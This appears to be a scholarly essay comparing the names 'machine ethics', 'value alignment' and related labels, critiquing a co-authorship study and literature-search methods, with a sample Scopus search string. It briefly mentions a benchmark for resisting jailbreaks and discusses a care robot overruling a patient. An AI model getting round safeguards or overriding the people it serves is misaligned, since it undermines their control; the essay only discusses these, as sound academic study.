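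In a sharper case from Dargasz, a delivery robot has to cross a narrow bridge over dangerous water. A man has fallen in and will drown unless the robot reaches him quickly, but a woman is standing on the bridge, and the robot might knock her off as it hurries past. A robot whose only rule is never to endanger anyone will wait, and the man will drown. Dargasz thinks that morality may well require the rescue, even though few people would call it safe behaviour. One could dispute this, especially if the woman is likely to fall, but doing so means making a moral argument. The designer therefore can't avoid ethics by asking only for safety.

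Dargasz built a simulated agent for such cases. It learns from a "moral judge", who tells it after a mistake which reason it overlooked or ranked too low. She places this work in machine ethics and also describes it as a problem of alignment with human moral values. She uses "alignment" broadly, so it can also refer to someone's intentions, practical goals or social norms, and safety can be one of its requirements. On this account, machine ethics is part of alignment.

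*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, August 2026) describes machine ethics and value alignment as overlapping disciplines. Knoks and Slavkovik find machine ethics closer to moral philosophy and often concerned with building agents that follow a particular moral theory. They also report that machine ethics would count a machine aligned with human values as an artificial moral agent, even though alignment researchers don't think of themselves as building such agents. This depends on a broad definition, under which any agent that can cause moral good or evil is a moral agent. Misselhorn's definition requires more. Knoks and Slavkovik write that it "remains to be seen" whether the two fields fundamentally disagree.

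One candidate is whether a machine's reasons matter. Knoks and Slavkovik imagine someone choosing between buying a plane ticket and giving the money to Doctors Without Borders. She responds well if she gives it because people are dying, but not if she gives it because most doctors have brown eyes, even though the donation does the same good. A test of behaviour alone can't distinguish the two cases. Knoks and Slavkovik worry that an agent trained on human feedback can justify its choices only by saying that they maximised the reward. A language model can write a more persuasive justification, but that justification may not describe what produced the answer.

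Researchers under both labels disagree about whether it is enough for a system to behave well. The Andersons insisted on reasons that a person can inspect, while a moral Turing test is based only on behaviour. Yudkowsky defined friendliness by behaviour, but Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theoretical understanding of why a system would behave well, because they considered even extensive testing insufficient.

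Definitions of alignment seem to differ on what a machine should do when the person it serves wants something wrong, such as having a neighbour's letters thrown away. Under task reliability, the machine should throw them away if its developers intended it to obey residents. A system that reliably pursued beneficial goals, as in MIRI's definition, presumably would not. Machine ethicists have no single answer either. The Andersons' robot would overrule a patient to prevent harm, but their advice program MedEthEx left the decision to a health-care worker.

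## Why the names have not merged

Machine ethics and value alignment overlap heavily, but the two names have stayed separate, partly because authors disagree about which larger field machine ethics belongs to.

### Three homes for machine ethics

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers machine ethics, along with privacy and bias, in its entry on the ethics of AI and robotics. Stenseke also calls machine ethics a subfield of AI ethics. The encyclopedia quotes the Andersons' definition, under which machine ethics tries to ensure that machines behave acceptably towards their users, and comments that this might include mere product safety.

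In *Learning How to Behave*, Malle and Scheutz describe developing a robot's moral competence as "one key aspect of robot ethics". Most authors would call this project machine ethics, because the competence includes moral norms, moral judgement and moral action. The chapter appeared in a German handbook of machine ethics, *Handbuch Maschinenethik*, so the same text has been classed under both names.

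In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) treat machine ethics as part of AI safety. They suggest that a large share of safety research falls into three areas: AI security, transparency and machine ethics. Machine ethics aims to create agents that behave ethically, "such as by not causing wanton harm". They treat risk as a combination of a hazard, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability to it. A driver, for example, can reduce the hazard by slowing down, the exposure by choosing a safer road and the vulnerability by wearing a seatbelt. Making a machine ethical reduces the hazard, because the machine itself becomes less dangerous.

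The same paper has another scheme, which divides safety research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. It doesn't use the term "machine ethics" and puts the work under alignment, as "moral decision-making". A model should detect when moral principles apply, evaluate the possible actions and carry out a suitable one, which is close to Moor's explicit ethical agent. One proposal is an automated "moral parliament", in which parts of the system represent different ethical beliefs and jointly inform its decisions. Hendrycks and Mazeika favor this partly for safety, because it would be harder to game than a single theory.

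They also rate moral decision-making as highly neglected, giving it three dots where transparency gets one. This is odd, since the subject had a symposium in 2005 and an anthology in 2011. They were presumably thinking of machine-learning researchers, few of whom had worked on it.

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) draw a stranger boundary in an earlier paper, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They list ethics with policy, privacy and fairness as related areas that they support but leave out of their scope. In the next paragraph, they count machine ethics among the avenues for safety that Russell and his co-authors identified in 2015. They also cite Gabriel's 2020 article on values and alignment for the "ethics" they leave out, although alignment is one of their own four problems.

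| Larger field | Who puts the work there | Why it belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethics | Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy; Stenseke | It raises moral questions about AI |
| Robot ethics | Malle and Scheutz | It concerns how robots behave |
| AI safety | Hendrycks and Mazeika | It makes AI systems less dangerous |

All of these placements can fit a single project. A program that stops a care robot from bullying residents, for example, raises moral questions, concerns a robot and makes the robot less dangerous. But they can't all fit machine ethics as a whole. The Andersons' advice program MedEthEx has no body, so it belongs to robot ethics only if "robot" includes software. The disagreement matters most when someone has to put machine ethics in one place, such as in a syllabus, a conference programme or a list of keywords.

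### What machines ought to do and what they can do

Stenseke blames much of the confusion on differences in training. Philosophers ask what machines ought to do and which machines people ought to build, while engineers ask what kind of morality they can implement. An engineer can therefore build a machine without explaining why anybody needs it. Stenseke complains that some philosophers speculate about machines that nobody could build, and that some computer scientists reduce a rich moral problem to an optimisation problem and then claim to have solved it.

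The two groups also use the same words differently. Philosophers in Kant's tradition connect autonomy with free will and dignity. In AI development, a machine is autonomous if it can do a task without human supervision, so a robotic vacuum cleaner qualifies. An engineer who calls her robot autonomous and a philosopher who denies it may not disagree about the robot itself.

Getting both groups to work together is the obvious remedy, but Stenseke warns of "disciplinary capture", in which one discipline's standards and methods take over a joint project. Suppose a philosopher and a programmer are designing a robot that wakes the residents of a care home. If the project adopts the programmer's standards, it represents dignity as a number between 0 and 1 and defines success as a higher average score in a simulation. The philosopher contributes a paragraph on possible consequences, and nobody asks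 whether the home should have the robot. If the project adopts the philosopher's standards, it may conclude that a machine without consciousness can't respect anyone's dignity, which leaves the programmer with nothing to build. Stenseke calls this "moral gatekeeping".

His evidence for capture by engineers includes a 2020 survey in which Tolmeijer and colleagues found that 28 of 50 implementations used deontology, consequentialism or both. He points out that these theories suit programmers, because moral rules resemble if-then statements and utilities resemble the rewards used in machine learning. This explanation is plausible, but the survey is weak evidence of capture, because philosophers also discuss these two theories more than most others, and 22 of the 50 implementations used something else.

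Stenseke's own remedy is a form on which researchers state assumptions that their training has taught them not to notice. It has ten topics. Filled in for the Andersons' reminder robot, it might look like this:

| Topic | What it asks | The reminder robot |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Does morality require it? | Not for acting correctly |
| Autonomy | In what sense is the machine autonomous? | It works without constant supervision |
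| Rationality | What counts as reasoning? | Comparing actions by their effects on three duties |
| Normative ethics | What makes an act right? | Ross's prima facie duties |
| Metaethics | What is morality, and who judges it? | Agreement among ethicists, at least in practice |
| Implementation | Top-down, bottom-up or both? | A fixed rule that a program learned from cases |
| Technology | Which computing method? | Inductive logic programming |
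| Research aim | What is the project trying to do? | Get a robot to act on an ethical principle |
| Justification | Why build it? | Nobody can supervise a care robot's every move |
| Technological assessment | Is it feasible now? | A simple version exists |

A philosopher who thinks morality requires consciousness would fill in the top row differently. She could still agree with the Andersons that the robot should report a dangerous refusal, and the form would make that agreement easier to see. The row on justification may be the hardest to fill in well. Stenseke cites Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, who examined and rejected six reasons machine ethicists give for building artificial moral agents, such as preventing harm and increasing public trust.

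The form might settle some arguments within machine ethics, but differences in training don't explain very well why there are so many names. If they were the main cause, philosophers would use one name and engineers another. Misselhorn and Segun each recommend such a split, but the Andersons and Allen's group used the same name for both the philosophy and the engineering. Gabriel draws a similar distinction within value alignment, between technical and normative questions.

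### Who writes with whom

The names might also persist because the people who use them rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured this for AI safety and AI ethics in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They use "safety" mainly for technical work on keeping advanced systems robust and under control, and "ethics" mainly for work on fairness, accountability and harm to society.

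Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conference venues between 2020 and 2025. Four of the venues cover machine learning or AI in general, five cover language processing and three specialise in ethics or safety. They kept the papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, which left about 11,800. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts and remove papers that were mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

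Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing its safety matches by its total safety and ethics matches. A score of 1 means pure safety, 0 means pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. They scored each author the same way, using all of the author's papers combined. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked those who had written together.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
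|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one group. Of the collaborations involving safety authors, 73.5% were only among safety authors, and the equivalent figure for ethics authors was 68.2%. The overall percentage can be higher than both because a collaboration between the groups lowers each group's percentage but counts once in the total. For example, 139 collaborations within safety, 107 within ethics and 50 between them would give 73.5% for safety (139 of 189), 68.2% for ethics (107 of 157) and 83.1% overall (246 of 296).

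Those invented numbers reproduce all three published percentages, which suggests that the calculation used only two groups. But 51% of the authors in the network are mixed. Under the study's definitions, a pure safety author can't have co-written any of these papers with a pure ethics author, because the paper would have to be both pure safety and pure ethics. Every collaboration between the groups must therefore involve a mixed author, so Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned each mixed author to the side that author leaned towards. If so, the 83.1% includes collaborations between people who have worked on both subjects, and the study is wrong to describe them all as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

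The labelling method also creates some of the separation. Two people who have written only two papers, both together, automatically get the same label, whatever they think of the other field. Roytburg and Miller tested their result against networks with randomly shuffled labels or randomly rewired links. Both procedures separate co-authors from the papers that gave them their labels, so neither can distinguish this automatic effect from a preference for one's own community. A better test would label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they wrote apart.

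The study also reports that the two groups depend on a few connecting authors. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics, and the best-connected 5% lie on 88.1%. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the top 5% still lie on 86.4%, so the whole network depends on a few prolific people, and the divide between safety and ethics adds very little to that dependence.

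When the best-connected authors are removed, these connections collapse more slowly in the real network than in the random ones, although Roytburg and Miller say they collapse much faster. In their figures, removing 200 authors lowers the top 5%'s share from 88.1% to 50.8% in the real network, from 86.4% to 47.5% with shuffled labels, and from 77.0% to 18.3% with rewired links.

Another test counts how many pairs of authors a chain of co-authors connects within a given number of steps. (Two people who have written a paper together are one step apart.)

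| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, ethics authors reach each other less often than they reach safety authors. Roytburg and Miller treat the 16.9% connection rate for mixed pairs (one ethics author and one safety author) as a sign of separation because it is below the 19.3% average for pairs within a group and the 21.5% they would expect with random labels. But that average combines closely connected safety authors with scattered ethics authors. At seven steps, the gap between the average and the mixed pairs is no longer statistically significant. Mixed pairs are the least connected of all only at three steps, which looks more like a preference for familiar colleagues than a division between two communities.

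### How vocabulary decides the groups

The study's labels depend heavily on the words that authors use. Its list of ethics keywords includes "machine ethics", and its safety list includes "value misalignment". Suppose a paper describes a care robot that weighs a resident's wishes against the resident's health, and its abstract contains no keywords other than these. If the abstract uses only "machine ethics", the paper scores 0 and counts as pure ethics. If it uses only "value misalignment", the paper scores 1 and counts as pure safety. If it uses both terms, the paper scores 0.5 and counts as mixed.

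Other keywords have similar problems. "Transparency" is an ethics keyword, but "AI transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" are safety keywords. "Honesty" counts as safety, and "human-in-the-loop" as ethics. Hendrycks and Mazeika's scheme would put both transparency and machine ethics under safety. Moving "machine ethics" to the other list probably wouldn't change the 83.1% much, because there are many other keywords. But it would change which community the machine ethicists appear to belong to.

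Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, 75 on safety, 75 on ethics and 75 on neither. The keywords caught 90.67% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers. The false-positive rates were 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics, which is why they needed the language model. The success rates are probably too high, since the safety and ethics papers in the test came from the same surveys as the keywords.

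The language model removed about 45% of the papers the keywords let through. Two people checked a sample of its decisions and mostly agreed with them, so it seems to have filtered out the false positives fairly well. But it couldn't recover any papers the keywords had missed, including perhaps a fifth of those on ethics. The model was also instructed to classify each paper as ethics or safety by its main topic, which could have made the groups less dependent on vocabulary, but the study used the keyword scores to form them.

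The choice of conferences matters at least as much for machine ethics. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they left out journals, and none of their venues specialises in robotics or philosophy. The Andersons' work, the roboethics roadmap and most of the philosophy of artificial morality appeared elsewhere or before 2020. The study therefore provides some evidence of a divide between AI safety and research on the social effects of AI, but it hardly shows how machine ethicists relate to either.

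### Should the fields unify?

Roytburg and Miller want safety and ethics to become one discipline. They recommend joint conference tracks, review panels drawn from both communities, and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together. They also propose shared benchmarks, one of which might require a model both to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its safeguards) and to treat demographic groups fairly.

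Jha and colleagues, who distinguish three competing meanings of alignment, call these suggestions "premature". They accept that the communities are fairly insular, but argue that counting who works with whom can't show whether the communities' goals are compatible. They cite the study to support their own, nearly opposite proposal, which is to sort reviewers by area because expertise is already separate.

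They also describe the result as "citation homophily", which is a mistake. Roytburg and Miller counted co-authorship and deliberately left out citations, which they considered a noisy measure of influence. People who never write together may still read and cite each other's work. A safety researcher could draw on many fairness papers and still count as completely insular by this measure. A separate study of citations would be needed to find out whether the two communities ignore each other.

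Jha and colleagues are right that the network can't show whether the goals conflict. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, but two groups with incompatible aims would also avoid writing together. The criticism is less damaging to the practical proposals. If resisting jailbreaks and treating groups fairly compete, a test that reports both is more useful, because developers can see how much of one they are giving up for the other. Roytburg and Miller intend their benchmark to expose such trade-offs.

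Each community benefits from having its own reviewers, because an expert on demographic bias may be a poor judge of a paper on deceptive models. But people who review only their own community's papers are less likely to notice that another community has already solved the problem under a different name. Including one outsider on each panel would reduce that risk without requiring anyone to agree on what alignment means.

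### Reasons to keep a name, and habit

Some of the names have stayed separate because they refer to different questions. A roboticist who uses "roboethics" to mean the ethical conduct of people who build robots has good reason not to call it "machine ethics", because readers would expect a paper on how robots should make decisions.

Names can also help authors reach particular readers. Hendrycks and colleagues expected most of their readers to be technical machine-learning researchers, and wrote about objectives, proxies and optimisation. Such readers can see that they could work on "value learning" with methods they already know, but they might skip a paper on artificial morality because they assume it is for philosophers. The name also affects where authors send a paper and who reviews it. Even IASEAI, an organisation founded to bring safety and ethics together, tends to separate them in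 its call for papers, according to Roytburg and Miller.

Others keep a name because they don't want to be associated with another. Some AI ethicists think that work on speculative catastrophes takes money and attention from people whom AI is harming now. Some engineers think that demands for justice are too vague to implement. People in either group are unlikely to adopt the other's label, even for work that both would support.

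Authors have not agreed on any difference between "machine ethics", "artificial morality" and "computational ethics", so the reasons above don't explain very well why all three survive as names for building moral machines. Habit seems a better explanation. A researcher who has used "machine ethics" in all her papers and her anthology would gain little from a new name and might make her earlier work harder to find.

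Habit is easier to overcome when a few people control a name. MIRI could drop "friendly AI" from its research agenda within weeks because the agenda was its own. Nobody has similar control over "machine ethics", which authors in several disciplines use, and proposals to replace it have usually added another name instead.

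## What the names do to a literature search

Every extra name gives people looking for earlier work another term to try. Someone who searches only for "machine ethics" may miss a paper that uses "artificial morality" throughout, which lowers the search's recall, the share of all relevant papers that it finds. A search for "robot ethics" will return irrelevant papers on whether robots should look after children, which lowers its precision, the share of its results that are relevant. Adding names to a search usually raises recall and lowers precision.

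### Seven names and 706 hits

In *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues surveyed attempts to build ethical machines and described their search in enough detail for others to check it. They looked for papers containing the word "implementation" and at least one of seven names: "machine ethics", "artificial morality", "machine morality", "computational ethics", "roboethics", "robot ethics" and "artificial moral agents". They searched again each time they added a name to the list, and stopped when no new names emerged.

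| Database | Hits |
|---|---|
| Springer Link | 247 |
| Scopus | 237 |
| IEEE Xplore | 113 |
| ScienceDirect | 48 |
| Wiley Online Library | 23 |
| Web of Science | 18 |
| ACM Digital Library | 16 |
| AAAI Publications | 4 |
| Total | 706 |

The databases differ so much partly because they search different parts of a paper. Springer Link searches the full text, while Web of Science searches mainly titles, abstracts and keywords. A paper that mentions robot ethics only once, in its body text, can therefore turn up in Springer Link but not in Web of Science.

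Of the 706 hits, 37 met the survey's criteria. A paper had to implement an ethical system or describe one in enough detail for someone else to implement it, and ethical behaviour had to be its main focus. Another 29 looked promising but did not meet the criteria. For both groups, Tolmeijer and colleagues checked related work and other publications by the same first authors, and they repeated this for each new paper until they found nothing more. They finished with 49 papers.

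The two measures are easy to calculate from these figures:

- precision = 37 / 706 = 5.2%
- recall = 37 / 49 = 75.5%

So about one hit in nineteen was useful, and roughly a quarter of the final papers came from following people and references.

Both percentages need some care. The 706 counts a paper once for each database that returned it, and Scopus covers much of what the publishers' own databases contain. Springer Link returned 247 results, presumably all different, so the number of distinct papers is between 247 and 706, and the precision is between 5.2% and 15%.

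The recall figure is correct only if all 37 papers found by the search were among the final 49, and some may not have been. The survey dropped any paper that described a system in less detail than another publication, so a fuller paper found by hand could have replaced one found by the search. If that happened five times, the search supplied only 32 of the 49, or 65%.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows how many relevant papers exist. Tolmeijer and colleagues found 49, and they acknowledge that they may have missed a few important ones. If they missed 30, the search's recall was 37 out of 79, or 47%.

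Requiring the word "implementation" probably made the search miss some papers. The word appears in only one of the 49 titles, and a paper can describe a working program in detail without using it. Only two titles contain one of the seven names, "Towards machine ethics" and "Introducing divine-command robot ethics", but 43 contain a word beginning with "ethic" or "moral". People who build these systems mostly use the title to say what the system is, such as an "ethical eldercare robot", and leave the name of the field for the abstract, the keywords or the references.

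### The names left out

"Value alignment" is not among the seven names, although the term was about five years old when Tolmeijer and colleagues submitted their survey in May 2019. Their method helps explain the omission, because it could only find names that appeared in papers using names already on the list. If alignment researchers rarely wrote "machine ethics", the search would have ended without reaching their work and still looked complete.

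They knew of the subject by the time they revised the survey in 2020, because they cite Gabriel's article on values and alignment. They also selected Stuart Armstrong's 2015 paper on how an artificial agent can adopt new values without its existing values interfering, which many people would call alignment research. It is hard to say how many other papers they missed because of the omission. Much alignment work of that period would have failed the requirement that ethical behaviour be the main focus.

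They deliberately left out "friendly AI". They explain in a footnote that the term describes theoretical approaches, and mistakenly credit it to "Yampolsky", presumably Roman Yampolskiy. The footnote cites *Creating Friendly AI* by Yudkowsky, who was using the term by 2000. They seem to have confused the two surnames, but a reader who trusted the footnote would look for the origins of friendly AI in the wrong person's work.

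The reason for the exclusion is only slightly better than the attribution. The survey's criteria would have removed purely theoretical papers anyway, so dropping the name saved some reading but also excluded any paper on friendly AI that did contain a design.

### Three reviews, three collections of papers

Two later reviews show how much the choice of names matters. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reused the seven names, added "value alignment", and said that authors use them all interchangeably. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) used none of the seven.

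| | Tolmeijer and colleagues | Vishwanath and colleagues | McKinlay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names or topics | The seven names | The seven names and "value alignment" | Value alignment, alignment problems, value-based reasoning, human preferences; also virtue ethics and social contracts |
| Also required | "Implementation" | "Reinforcement learning" | A word for AI or agents |
| Databases | 8 | 7 | 1 (Scopus) |
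| Hits | 706 | 605 | 734 |
| Papers kept from the search | 37 | 48 or 62 | 128 |
| Papers after following references | 49 | None added | 172 |

Some of these numbers are unreliable. Vishwanath and colleagues give 62 papers in their introduction and 48 in their account of the selection, while their tables cite 50 different works. One of the 50, filed under virtue ethics, is a well-known paper on explaining the predictions of classifiers. It was probably cited by mistake for the previous entry in the reference list, a paper on machine ethics and virtue whose first author is also called Ribeiro. Without it, the tables cite 49. McKinlay and colleagues report 734 hits, but the hits listed in their appendix add up to 726. The difference of eight is the number of papers they kept from their last search, so they may have counted those papers twice.

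Of the 734 results from the value alignment search, 128 were relevant, a precision of 17%, which is over three times that of Tolmeijer and colleagues' search. That doesn't make it a better search, because McKinlay and colleagues accepted theoretical papers, which the earlier survey rejected, and counting more papers as relevant raises precision. They found 44 of their 172 papers through references, about a quarter, as in the earlier survey, even though they followed references for only one round.

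A small choice in their search could also let in irrelevant papers. An asterisk in a search term stands for any ending, so their "AI*" matches "AI" but also "aim", "aid" and "air". Nearly any abstract that says "we aim to" would count as mentioning AI. This may be partly why they had to exclude papers mentioning genomes and protein sequences, where "alignment" means something else.

The three collections have few papers in common. The survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues shares one paper with the reinforcement learning review, by Wu and Lin, and at least two with the value alignment review. The two later reviews share at least fourteen. (The last two counts are minimums, because the reference list of the value alignment review doesn't include all 172 papers.)

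Different names are only part of the explanation. The papers that Tolmeijer and colleagues selected run up to 2018, and only ten of the 49 in the reinforcement learning review are that old. But the two reviews match poorly even where their periods and topics overlap. Tolmeijer and colleagues selected two systems based on reinforcement learning. The later review includes Wu and Lin's but not the other, which comes from a 2016 workshop paper by Abel and colleagues called "Reinforcement learning as a framework for ethical decision making". That title fits the review's topic closely but contains none of the eight names, and Vishwanath and colleagues didn't search the publications of AAAI, which published the paper. Either fact could explain the omission.

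Surveys that use the same name seem to agree more on which systems to include. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) also surveys machine ethics, and it describes the systems of Abel, Dennis, Lindner, and Vanderelst and Winfield, all of which Tolmeijer and colleagues included. Both surveys also cover Ronald Arkin's ethical controls for military robots, but one includes his 2007 report and the other cites a 2008 paper, so someone who matched the two lists by title would miss the overlap.

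The overlap between the two later reviews comes with a loss of precision. In one of the papers they share, a robot chef learns to cook what its owner likes. Vishwanath and colleagues include it, but comment that such work seems to be more about learning preferences than about ethics. A searcher who adds "value alignment" has to expect such papers and decide beforehand whether to include them.

### Estimating what everyone missed

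Ecologists have a method for counting fish in a lake without draining it. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later catch some more. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake. The same reasoning works for papers. If one search finds *n*₁ relevant papers, another finds *n*₂, and *m* papers are in both, then *m*/*n*₂ is an estimate of the first search's recall, which is *n*₁/N. Setting these equal and solving for the total gives

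N = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

For example, if one search finds 40 relevant papers, another finds 30, and 20 appear in both, the estimated total is 60. Together the searches find 50 different papers, so both missed about ten.

Here is what the formula gives for the three reviews:

| Reviews compared | Papers in each | Shared | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics and reinforcement learning | 49 and 49 | 1 | 2,401 |
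| Machine ethics and value alignment | 49 and 172 | 2 | 4,214 |
| Reinforcement learning and value alignment | 49 and 172 | 14 | 602 |

These estimates can't all be right, and probably none is. The formula assumes that both searches cover the same kind of paper, but these reviews had different criteria and periods. When few papers overlap, the estimate is also very sensitive to the exact number. Two more shared papers in the middle row would lower it from 4,214 to 2,107.

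The formula also assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that a paper found by one search is neither more nor less likely to be found by the second. This assumption fails when different communities use different names. Suppose there are 200 relevant papers, 100 by machine ethicists and 100 by alignment researchers. A search for "machine ethics" finds 60% of the machine ethicists' papers and 5% of the alignment researchers', and a search for "value alignment" does the reverse. Each finds 65 papers. In each community, 60% of 5% of the papers, or three, turn up in both searches, so the searches share six. The estimate is 65 × 65 / 6, or about 704 papers, when there are only 200.

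The estimate can also be too low. Suppose both searches find 60% of the same 100 easy-to-find papers, perhaps famous ones with obvious titles, and 5% of the other 100. Each search again finds 65 papers, but they now share about 36, and the estimate drops to about 117.

Roytburg and Miller found that most co-authorship stays within AI safety or AI ethics, so separate communities are a realistic concern when comparing these two names. Reviewers can reduce the problem by using every name in both searches and varying something else, such as by comparing a database search with a set of papers found only through references. References tend to lead back to the famous papers, however, which lowers the estimate. Even a rough estimate of the number of missed papers can be useful, because most reviews mention them only in a sentence about limitations.

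### One name is never enough

George Furnas and three colleagues studied a similar problem in 1987, in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*. They asked people to name things such as text-editing operations and categories of goods for sale. In every area they studied, two people chose the same word less than 20% of the time. A computer system that recognised only its designer's favourite word would fail people 80% to 90% of the time in many common situations. They proposed letting a system accept as many alternative names as people use.

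Researchers share a technical vocabulary, so they presumably agree more often than the people in that study, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose that 40% of relevant papers use "machine ethics", 30% "value alignment", 15% "robot ethics", and 5% each of three other names, and that no paper uses two. Someone who searches for the most popular name finds 40% of the papers. But people tend to search for the name they use themselves. If they choose names in the same proportions as the papers do, they find on average 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 3 × 0.05², or 28%. Searching for the two most popular names finds 70% and adding the third finds 85%, while each of the other three adds only 5%.

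Subject headings could in principle remove the need to guess, because an indexer groups papers on one subject whatever their authors call it. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, has categories for both machine ethics and robot ethics. These are useful for philosophical work, but someone has to file each paper correctly, and specialists dispute the boundary between the two categories.

The classification used by ACM, the main international association for computing, helps less. The survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues appears there under artificial intelligence, the philosophical and theoretical foundations of AI, and social and professional topics. None of these headings mentions ethics, so a reader browsing them would find the survey among many papers on other subjects. The survey's keywords aren't much more helpful, because they include only two of the seven names that Tolmeijer and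 colleagues searched for, "machine ethics" and "artificial morality".

Some newer search tools compare meanings. They turn each abstract into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then rank papers by how close their lists are to that of a query or a sample paper. A common measure of closeness multiplies two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but with only two per text, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0.

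A search like this could find the paper by Abel and colleagues from a query about robots that learn to act morally, even if the query and the paper share no name for the field. But it ranks everything, so the searcher has to decide where to stop reading. It may also rank a survey of what the public thinks about moral robots very close to a paper on building one. Its results may change when the company behind it updates its model, which makes the search hard for others to repeat. It seems best for finding extra papers and unfamiliar words, starting from at least one sample paper for each name.

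### A search string and how to test it

A researcher can also test search words on the papers collected by the three reviews before running a search. The table shows how many titles each set of words would catch. The last column covers the fourteen papers from which McKinlay and colleagues drew the most material for their themes.

| Words in the title | Machine ethics survey (49) | Reinforcement learning review (49) | Value alignment review (14) |
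|---|---|---|---|
| The seven names or "value alignment" | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| ethic*, moral* | 43 | 25 | 4 |
| The same, and align* | 43 | 32 | 11 |
| The same, and words for norms, virtue, deontology and utilitarianism | 47 | 39 | 13 |

Ordinary moral words work far better as search terms than the names of the field, but they work best in the machine ethics collection. In the other two collections, the search term "align" makes a large difference.

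The words in the last row came from titles in the first two collections that the shorter lists had missed, so their scores there are inflated. The third collection is a fairer test because ten of its fourteen papers aren't in the other two. The full list matches nine of those ten but misses "Embedding Values in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems". Adding "value" would fix that, but would also bring in papers about numerical values. No list of moral words will match "Learning Not to Spoof", a paper in the reinforcement learning review that uses a simulated financial market.

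This string for Scopus combines the names with the ordinary words:

```
( TITLE-ABS-KEY ( "machine ethics" OR "machine morality"
    OR "robot ethics" OR roboethics OR "computational ethics"
    OR "artificial morality" OR "artificial moral agent*"
    OR "friendly AI" OR "value align*" OR "AI alignment" )
  OR TITLE ( ethic* OR moral* OR align* OR norm OR norms
    OR normative OR virtue* OR virtuous OR deont*
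    OR utilitarian* ) )
AND TITLE-ABS-KEY ( machine* OR robot* OR agent* OR multiagent*
    OR autonomous OR artificial OR AI OR computational
    OR automat* )
```

The string lists "norm", "norms" and "normative" separately because "norm*" would also match "normal". It avoids "virtu*" because that would match "virtual". "AI" has no asterisk, as explained earlier. The search allows the words for machines to appear in the abstract or keywords because many relevant titles don't contain one. Of the 43 titles in the machine ethics survey with "ethic" or "moral", 17 have none of these words.

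The table tests only the part of the string that searches titles, and it doesn't measure precision. Precision will be low, since the string also matches papers on the ethics of using AI and on computational methods for aligning gene sequences. Limiting the search to computer science and to arts and humanities, where Scopus puts philosophy, should remove much of the biology. Limiting it to computer science alone, as McKinlay and colleagues did, risks missing papers by philosophers.

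Anyone adapting the string to their own subject could proceed like this:

1. Write down what makes a paper relevant without using any of the names. "Describes a program that takes ethical considerations into account when it chooses" will do. "Is about machine ethics" will not.
2. Collect about 30 papers that are known to be relevant, with some from each community, and set ten aside.
3. Improve the string until it finds most of the other 20. For each one it misses, check whether the database contains the paper at all, because better words can't find a paper that isn't there.
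4. Try the string on the ten papers set aside. If it finds only five, go back to the previous step, and use new papers for the next test.
5. Read a random sample of 200 hits before reading everything. If ten are relevant, the precision is about 5%, though with a sample this small it could easily be anywhere from 3% to 9%. For 3,000 hits, that means somewhere between 80 and 270 relevant papers.
6. Remove duplicates, read the rest, and follow references in both directions, to the works a paper cites and to later works that cite it, until a round adds nothing new.
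7. Publish the string, the date, the hits from each database before and after removing duplicates, and a full list of the papers kept, marking how each one turned up. With such lists, readers could calculate recall without assuming that all the papers from the search survived, and could count the papers that two reviews share without piecing them together from references.

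## What the names do to the comparison of results

A reader who has found papers under several names still has to work out whether their results answer the same question. For example, the Andersons' reminder robot decides when to tell a doctor that a patient has refused a drug. Researchers working under five different labels could all study this robot and report success, but mean different things by "success". The table uses one common meaning of each label, although authors disagree about what most of the labels mean.

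| Label | Question | Data | Product | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | Does the robot follow an acceptable ethical principle? | Cases with ethicists' verdicts | A rule and the choices it leads to | The choices match the verdicts, and the robot can cite its rule |
| Artificial morality | Does the robot act for reasons? | The design of its internal states | An artificial moral agent | States that work like beliefs and desires explain what it does |
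| Computational ethics | Can a computer apply the principle in time? | Formal duties, sample inputs, running times | A working program | Correct outputs within the time limit |
| Roboethics | Should a care home use the robot, and who answers for it? | Interviews, contracts, incident records | Guidelines for makers and staff | Patients know what the robot reports, and somebody is responsible |
| Value alignment | Does the robot do what the patient wants? | Patients' choices and answers | An estimate of each patient's preferences | Patients rarely object to what it does |

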